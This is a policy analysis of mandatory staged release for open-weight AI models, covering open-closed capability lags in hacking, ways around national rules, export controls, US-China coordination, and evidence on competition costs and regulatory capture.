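The evidence is mixed on whether open models lag further behind in hacking than in other abilities. CAISI found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2's hacking than for its overall ability, while Epoch AI's two indexes show a longer lag for hacking. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out, but The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at writing exploits. A regulator should therefore measure the lag separately for each dangerous ability and ignore the general indexes when deciding how long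 a stage should last.

Raschka counts only closed models available to the public, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Counting this way is suitable for estimating when ordinary attackers gain an ability. But defenders with vetted access to a model start work before its public release, so they have more time to prepare than his figures suggest.

Extending a trend into the future is riskier still. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) drew a line through open models' lags on one general index and found that the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. He did not take the forecast very seriously because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

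A legislature should not rely on extrapolating the trends in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) any more than on Dborin's line. Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

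### How much time a national stage can buy

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A national law requiring staged release cannot add much to that time if foreign developers keep releasing open models.

Suppose the developer of Larch, the imaginary flaw-finding model, wants to publish the weights two months after a closed model first reached Larch's level. If the lag is four to seven months, a foreign open-weight model will match Larch two to five months after the planned release. A 90-day delay could be useful throughout or only for the first 60 days. A one-year delay would be useless for at least its last seven months.

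Some models are already weaker than an open model from another country when they are released. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, almost four weeks after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger model. A US staging duty would have delayed Ergo without protecting anyone, unless Ergo had a dangerous ability that Kimi lacked. The duty would matter far more if an American company wanted to publish the weights of a model like Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Raschka's index when Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337.

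Open models may also take more or less time to match the next big advance than they did in the past. AISI warned in July that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would match the sudden jumps in hacking ability it had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 has since provided some evidence on this. According to Z.AI figures in *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model scored 84.5 on a test of finding flaws, slightly above Fable 5's 83.8. Z.AI published its weights 80 days after Fable 5's release.

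GLM-5.3 remained further behind at exploiting flaws, though it scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. That is close to the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced less than five months earlier. The comparison is rough because Z.AI and CAISI ran the test differently, and Z.AI's score for GLM-5.2 was three points higher than CAISI's.

The end of the lag has practical consequences. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. It did so for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

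### Ways around a national rule

Foreign developers can publish first, as Moonshot did before Amazon. A domestic firm could also move its release abroad. No developer has had a reason to do this, because no staging rule exists yet, but it would be easy under a badly written law. If the law covered only publication within the United States, a company could train a model in California and send the weights to a subsidiary in another country to publish.

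The duty should apply to the company that trained or controls the model, wherever the company releases it, because moving a whole training operation is much harder than moving a release. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the world's computing capacity. A new company could still choose to start elsewhere, and a law could do little about that.

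Users can download a model from a foreign website. A government would struggle to detect private downloads, so a staging law should regulate developers and large distributors rather than individual users.

### GLM-5.2 and the suspension of Fable 5

Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, the day after the Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call the launch the market's reply. They also mention an open model from Rio de Janeiro's city government and a Japanese model advertised as free from export-control risk, and write that "none of this was coincidence".

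The order of events does not prove that. Training a model like GLM-5.2 takes time, so Z.AI must have had it almost ready before the directive. The suspension may have influenced the launch date, and it suited Z.AI's promise of access without borders. But according to SemiAnalysis, Z.AI did not put the weights on Hugging Face until 16 June, so nobody could download them there for the first four days of the suspension.

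Usage data would be better evidence that customers switched. Graylin and Rosenwasser use figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. This growth began long before the suspension. OpenRouter's customers can also change models with little effort, unlike a company that has a contract with Anthropic.

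Researchers would need daily usage figures to separate the effect of the suspension from the trend, and Graylin and Rosenwasser give none. If the suspension drove people to GLM-5.2, its use should have grown faster than that of other new models after 12 June, and that growth should have slowed once Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Price is another explanation. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, developers could get abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost.

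Anthropic's customers also had closer substitutes than GLM-5.2. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed online throughout, and CAISI found both better at hacking than GLM-5.2. Customers who chose GLM-5.2 may have wanted a model that no government could switch off. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate".

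A legal duty to stage the release of weights would probably push fewer customers away than the June directive did, because the hosted model would stay available. It would mainly affect customers who need a copy on their own machines, and they could use a foreign model while they waited.

### Where governments still have leverage

Export controls cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work at the right chokepoints. Before publication, the weights themselves are an obvious chokepoint. After publication, a government can act only on the things people need to find and run the model. American controls on exporting weights also do nothing about a model that a Chinese company trains and publishes in China.

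A country with a large market could use it as leverage by requiring foreign developers to complete the same stages before they sell hosted access to its citizens or businesses. That would matter to a company with customers there, but not to one that gives its weights away and sells nothing in the country.

A staging law that copied the $500 million revenue threshold in California's and New York's laws would leave out Z.AI, the developer of what was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world in June 2026. CAISI reports that Z.AI's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, it would not pass the threshold until 2028.

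Controlling access through hosting platforms is quicker. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, which has to obey American law. Removal notices like those suggested for leaked weights could therefore also cover restricted foreign models, though they would have the same limits.

Cloud companies may be more important, because the largest models need expensive hardware. Cornelißen puts the minimum memory for running GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Many businesses will therefore use a copy that someone else hosts, and some hosts are American. NVIDIA, for example, began offering GLM-5.2 worldwide on 2 July. A law could stop such companies from offering a restricted model as a ready-made service. Stopping customers from renting chips and loading the weights privately would be much harder, because the cloud company would have to inspect what they run.

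Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3 requires organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before they offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). A regulator could ask the largest hosts for the same kind of review.

Chip controls work more slowly. They can make it harder to train a strong model, but they cannot hold back a particular release once the developer has finished training. Graylin and Rosenwasser consider them a failure because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of restrictions, but it might have narrowed faster without them. Beijing has also discouraged its companies from buying some of the American chips they were allowed to, which weakens the threat of withholding more.

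Governments can also pay developers to release models in stages. Hedlin proposes that the US government commit tens of billions of dollars to American open-weight models that meet standards for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. The government could require developers to complete the release stages as one of those standards. This would reward American developers for waiting, but would give Chinese developers no reason to wait.

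### China's rules on open release

China already requires every AI service for the public to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. They see this as proof that review need not stop a fast-moving industry. But the requirement applies to public services and does not oblige developers to stage the release of open models. Chinese developers have kept publishing weights under it.

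The Chinese government has not settled on a policy for open weights. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating the call for open source as a decision, because Chinese policy routinely includes both development and security as goals without specifying which takes priority.

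Chinese officials have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI limits on overseas access to the best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Later in July, Li's *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (2026) reported that Beijing was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. A proposal for new export controls followed in October. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing could cut off open models, not that it was about to. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than two weeks later.

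If China did stop these releases, other countries' staging rules would become more effective. Without Chinese models, the best open-weight model on Raschka's index would be Ergo, and the lag on 3 December would have been 177 days instead of 93. But China could withhold its models from foreigners for commercial or military reasons without giving foreign defenders early access, so such a ban would serve only part of a staging law's purpose.

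Some Chinese developers already delay publication by choice, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later. In the meantime, it offered a service that used the model to scan code for flaws (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Two weeks is short, but negotiators can build on this existing practice.

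### Acting alone, with allies or with China

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of partners could matter. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability, and developers finish an open-weight match after an average of four months in China, eight in the United States and 16 in allied countries. These numbers are invented, though the order of the first two fits Raschka's results. If each group's chance of finishing is constant over time and independent of the others', their monthly rates are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16.

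Now suppose some of these countries make developers wait six months between finishing a model and publishing its weights. Let R be the combined rate of all three groups and r the combined rate of those with no such rule. The average time until the first match becomes public is

(1 − e^(−6r))/r + e^(−6r)/R.

| Countries with a six-month delay | Average time until a public match |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3 months |
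| United States | 3.1 months |
| United States and allies | 3.6 months |
| United States and China | 6.6 months |
| All three groups | 8.3 months |

In this example, the United States gains less than a month by acting alone. Allies add only about two weeks, because their developers are rarely the first to publish. China's participation adds far more. If American developers were usually first, a US rule would account for most of the time gained.

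Allies would still help in ways the calculation leaves out. If the United States, the EU and Japan all required cloud companies and hosting sites to respect the same restrictions, a foreign developer that ignored them would lose access to several large markets. Domestic firms would also have fewer countries to move a release to. The EU could join this arrangement without a new law if its AI Office used its existing powers to restrict particular models.

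A US-China agreement would be the most valuable and the hardest to get. In July Li described a forthcoming AI dialogue between the two governments, and Trump received Xi in Washington on 24 September. Writing that day, Hedlin still treated shared rules for open-weight models as an eventual possibility. He thinks an agreement would be easier if both countries had leading open-weight models, because each would give up something similar. Otherwise China might see an American proposal as an attempt to cripple its industry.

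A fixed delay would be a better start for such an agreement than an evidence gate. Anyone can see when a developer opens a hosted service and when it publishes the weights, so each government could check that the other was enforcing the delay. With an evidence gate, each would have to trust tests that the other had run on an unpublished model. The governments could begin by applying the delay to models that pass a shared test of hacking ability, and make it somewhat longer than the two weeks Z.AI chose for itself.

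### The case for a partial rule

Hedlin opposes a US ban on open-weight models because it would leave the rest of the world to Chinese ones, some of which have weaker safeguards. CAISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested. This argument is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a delay of a few months, after which the American model would be available too. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

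A national rule is most useful when a domestic model is well ahead of everything people can download. By the time of the British and American tests of Kimi K3, the leading US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, compared with the 54.4 that Z.AI later reported for GLM-5.3. If an American company published the weights of one of those models, it could give attackers an ability they could not get from China. The United States could prevent that without other countries' agreement.

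To avoid pointless delays, the law should let a regulator end a stage when a foreign developer publishes a model with the same dangerous abilities, as it would for an independent copy made domestically. The regulator would need to test foreign models quickly. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 appeared within about a month of the weights' release, which is fast for a government but would take up a third of a 90-day stage. During that month, a domestic developer should be able to submit its own comparison and ask for a provisional decision.

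## Evidence on competition and regulatory capture

Critics of mandatory staged release claim that it would cost small developers proportionally more than large ones. They also claim that large companies would shape the rules for their own benefit, which political scientists call regulatory capture. These claims need separate evidence, because officials could write a rule without industry's help that still burdens start-ups, and a company could capture a regulator by persuading it to impose no requirements.

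### What a wait would cost

Testing costs about the same whatever the size of the developer. Suppose the required tests cost $2 million per model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of training this year's most advanced models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The tests would add 0.5% to the costs of a company that spends $400 million. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) estimated that the computing needed to train a model with 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, cost about $7 million. The tests would add 29% to that cost.

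Delay harms a developer most when it has nothing to sell until it publishes its model. If competitors will overtake the model within six months, a 90-day wait uses up half that period. A start-up that spends $3 million a month would also need another $9 million from investors to survive the wait, while a company with a busy hosted service would keep earning.

A compulsory hosted stage would make developers pay to run the model. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that the files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes. Just holding one copy in memory would take at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which would cost about $500,000 at $25,000 a chip. Renting the chips for three months would be cheaper, but a small developer might have to rent from a competitor, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest cloud services, also develop their own models.

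Mandatory staged release would also cost customers money. When weights are public, many companies can host the model, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that competition among them pushes prices towards the cost of computing. During a hosted stage, only the developer and its chosen partners can sell access. A developer with a popular service could profit from delaying the release of the weights, at the expense of its customers and of independent hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks.

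Companies that never publish weights would have none of these costs. The duty would not delay Anthropic's Claude models, which are offered only through hosted services, but it would delay the free models that compete with them. It would therefore favour closed developers even if compliance cost nothing.

### The open-weight letter and Amodei's reply

These arguments became urgent in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's success had alarmed Silicon Valley and that the Trump administration was considering action against open models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter defending open weights, with 25 signatories. OpenAI and Google soon signed it too, and by September Slater put the total at more than 250. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026),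 lists Amazon as a signatory but not Anthropic.

The signatories argue that open weights create competition among cloud companies and chip makers as well as model developers, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admit that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They do not say when a restriction would stop being premature, and they argue against prohibition without discussing a temporary delay.

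Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic, writing that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people misusing them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. He also doubted that broad access always helps defenders more than attackers, fearing that a model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus while defences would take years to put in place.

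Both sides have money at stake. As ComplexDiscovery points out, Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run downloaded models, Meta and Mistral publish weights, and the venture capital firms on the list fund start-ups that cannot afford the leading closed models. Anthropic sells hosted access and had published no open-weight model by late July, according to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed that closed developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones.

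These interests are a reason to check the arguments, but they don't make them wrong. Concessions are more informative, because companies seldom make them for profit. Amodei acknowledged that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and that a ban would protect American AI companies from that competition. OpenAI and Google also seem to have signed against their interests as sellers of closed models, though signing didn't commit them to anything.

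David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of using fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models. This is a good answer for a start-up with an ordinary model, but it is less convincing for an open-weight developer whose model approaches the best closed ones, the kind of competitor most likely to take Anthropic's customers.

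The tests could also stop such a developer permanently. BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* reports that in June Amodei had proposed compulsory outside audits, with the release of unsafe models "blocked or reversed". An open-weight model would have to pass before publication, and a highly capable one might never pass if tested with its safeguards removed. Amodei's policy could therefore be a de facto ban on open weights for the most capable models.

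*Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the open-source project Drupal, takes a position between the two. He supports open weights and warns that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy could protect them without making anyone safer. But he would let a government block publication if it had clear evidence that a release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, though he expected one eventually. He and Amodei would both let governments stop a dangerous release, but they differ mainly on who has to prove the danger, which also determines how much of the burden falls on developers.

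### How European privacy law affected small firms

Nobody has measured how a legal duty to stage releases affects competition, because no country has one. Writers on AI policy often look instead to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable on 25 May 2018. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites in 2018, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which outside companies each site used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. When the GDPR took effect, sites dropped some of these suppliers and were more likely to keep the largest.

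| Suppliers | Use after one week | Use at end of 2018 | Market concentration after one week | Market concentration at end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −15% | Back to earlier level | +17% | Back to earlier level |
| Advertising | −24% | −6% | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Suppliers owned by Facebook and Google accounted for much of the increase in concentration. The one-week figures are the most reliable, because websites had been adding suppliers for years and the later recovery may partly reflect that trend. The researchers measured market shares but not prices. Enforcement was also weak, since regulators fined no one in this market until the end of 2020.

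The 17% figure is a poor forecast for AI because the GDPR applied to almost any company that handled Europeans' data, whereas a staging duty would cover only a few models a year. The likely cause of the change is more relevant. Johnson and colleagues suggest that customers may prefer large suppliers because they expect a better product or less legal risk. If a staging law punished cloud companies for offering restricted models, those companies might similarly refuse to host models from developers they did not know. A public list of restricted models, which hosting sites would need anyway, would reduce that risk.

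Johnson and colleagues also found that websites with a small share of European visitors dropped more suppliers than those with a large share. They suspect this happened because the maximum fine was 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, however little of it came from Europe. A similar penalty in a staging law could lead a foreign developer with few local customers to leave the market instead of completing the stages.

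Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker reach a related conclusion with a mathematical model in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure*. In their model, privacy rules that rely on users' consent impose costs on every firm but hurt small and new firms most, because such rules favour companies with a wide range of services. Waiting for permission to release a model is different from asking users for consent, but a wide range of products would help there too, because a company could rely on income from its other products while it waited.

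Estimates of what AI rules cost are much weaker evidence. In *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, Rinehart (2025) used four language models to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions. The estimates ranged from $2 million to $6 million per firm over a decade. The high estimate averages $600,000 a year, which is 0.12% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 6% for one that earns $10 million. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* found that language models' cost estimates were much higher than official ones and took this as a sign that officials underestimate costs. But a gap between two unreliable methods does not show which one is wrong, and neither estimate concerned testing or hosting a model before publication.

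*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a duty to document the case for a model's safety would fall on a few developers that could afford it. This is convincing for companies with budgets like Anthropic's or Google's, but a law on open weights would also have to cover much smaller developers like Z.AI, for which the cost deserves more attention.

### Whether companies have shaped AI rules

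Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so showing that a company lobbied is not enough to prove it. They held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, but many worried about the industry's influence. In 15 of the interviews, experts said companies influenced which problems officials discussed, and in 13 they mentioned direct lobbying.

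Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One of the three thought that AI companies weren't seeking this advantage because they had not yet sold their products successfully. That reason no longer holds, since Kahn cites an August 2026 report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year. Another thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars. This is still a fair point about the most expensive models, but not about small developers that publish cheaper ones.

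*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 news articles about the EU's negotiations over its AI Act and three international AI summits for signs of capture. It counted 249 instances, most commonly of companies and politicians portraying regulation as red tape or a threat to innovation. The open-weight letter's warning about restrictions that "drive innovation overseas" fits this pattern, though it may be true. The count depends on what journalists chose to report, and it does not show whether the arguments changed any rule.

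*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. It analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI to see whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence that nobody else can match. Universities seem to provide more of this evidence than companies do. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

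Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through public comments alone. However, citations are only a rough guide to influence. Earlier studies they review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, and companies can also make their case in private meetings. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may be leaving the detailed legal argument to their associations.

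Regulatory capture could make a staging rule stricter or weaker, depending on which companies influence it. Closed developers might support a long hosted stage, because they already host their models and the rule would slow only their open competitors. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described this strategy as writing a company's existing practices into law and forcing competitors to match them. Chip makers and open-weight developers might instead want a danger threshold so high that no model reaches it.

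Leading companies are already helping to write standards. In October 2026 the White House and some of these companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation. Officials need the companies' knowledge, so the companies' involvement does not prove capture. But experts told Wei and colleagues that earlier voluntary commitments had set the agenda for regulation. Before copying a voluntary standard into a staged-release law, Congress should ask developers who did not help write it what compliance would cost them.

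### Who gains when there is no rule

Leaving staged release voluntary also favours some developers. A company that skips safety tests can release its model before a more careful competitor. The federal review exempts open-weight models, so only closed developers face the delay. The trade publication Forkast argues that this gives open-weight developers a financial advantage. Forkast overstates the burden, since the review is voluntary, but the exemption does treat competitors differently.

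Informal rules help companies with good connections. After the government let Fable 5 return, Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) described federal policy as a licensing system in practice, with opaque rules that officials seemed to make up as they went along. A large company can keep staff in Washington to find out what officials want, so a start-up would be better off with a published rule, even a demanding one.

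Kahn compares AI companies with restaurants. Food safety rules are probably easier for large chains to follow, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is safer. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist. It is less helpful for estimating the burden of regulation, because opening a restaurant does not require a $2 million test.

### Testing the remedies

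Exempting weaker models would remove the largest unnecessary cost, but it matters how a law defines them. A threshold based on computing power is simple and spares small developers at first. *Certified Safe* (2024) projected that the cost of training a model with the abilities found at its threshold would fall from more than $150 million to $1 million by 2028, or about 3.5-fold a year. If the threshold stayed the same, it would gradually cover small companies, but raising it could exempt dangerous models. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that California requires a state department to recommend updates to its law every year.

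A threshold based on marginal risk would avoid this problem, but developers would need a test to find out whether the law covered their model. The agency should therefore offer a short, free screening test. Most small developers would then have nothing more to do. A start-up with an exceptionally capable model would still face the full process, as it should if the model is dangerous.

Public money could help pay for that process. If each full test costs $2 million, the agency could charge a developer 0.5% of its annual revenue, up to the full cost. A company earning $10 million would pay $50,000, and one earning $400 million or more would pay the full $2 million. The fee would not compensate developers for lost time, and Sacks warns of "long queues" for testing and approval. Deadlines would limit those queues only if the agency had enough staff to meet them. The agency should also publish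 how long each review took, so that small developers could see whether large ones were getting faster reviews.

Free hosting would help developers without their own service. The government could run the restricted model for approved defenders and researchers, who would pay nothing during the wait. This would also meet part of the open-weight letter's request for more computing power. The service should not be open to ordinary customers, or taxpayers would subsidise commercial sales.

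Publishing the reasons for each decision is the agency's cheapest safeguard against favouritism. It could disclose the threshold, the model's score and the public model it used for comparison, and leave out details that would help an attacker. Competitors could then check whether it had treated similar models alike, which they can't do under the federal framework because it is still secret. Slater finds that taking part in lawmaking demands legal and technical expertise that many open-source developers lack, so they may need help to use this information. Grants for independent experts would give these developers representation that doesn't depend on Nvidia or Meta.

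Officials who review AI models may be tempted to please a future employer. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how serious a problem the movement of staff between government and industry already was, but one expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. A two-year ban on joining a company whose model an official had reviewed would weaken this temptation, but it would also make recruitment harder, since AI specialists can earn far more in industry. The ban should therefore apply only to the few officials who decide on releases, not to every tester. Companies should also not be allowed to pay for those officials' posts.

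### Open weights in exchange for antitrust protection

AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute proposed that closed developers contribute to competition in return. A company that claimed the protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once they had passed independent risk evaluations.

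Commentators disagree about whether the companies need antitrust protection. Felstead (2025) explains that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter useful cooperation on safety, because competitors that share information or agree to limit what they sell can break the law. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, favour a bill to reassure the companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. If existing law already allows most of this cooperation, the protection would add little, and few companies would publish weights to get it.

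The trade is still attractive because it would correct the main imbalance in a staging duty. Closed developers would no longer benefit from their competitors' delays without publishing anything themselves. Customers would get more American models to run on their own machines, and a predictable schedule would let start-ups plan products around those models.

The law would need careful drafting. A company could comply by publishing a model so old that nobody wanted it, so the law should set a maximum age or a minimum level of ability. A company whose models repeatedly failed the risk evaluation could keep its antitrust protection while publishing nothing. The protection should therefore lapse after a set period unless the company releases a smaller, safer model instead, such as the small analogs that Upadhyay and colleagues proposed.

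Antitrust protection is also risky because companies that meet to discuss security could agree to delay their open-weight releases or lobby together for a longer hosted stage. Congress should limit the protection to specific security work, require meeting records, and exclude any agreement about prices or release dates. A start-up that publishes all its weights would gain little from the trade and would still have to wait, so it would also need the help with testing and hosting.
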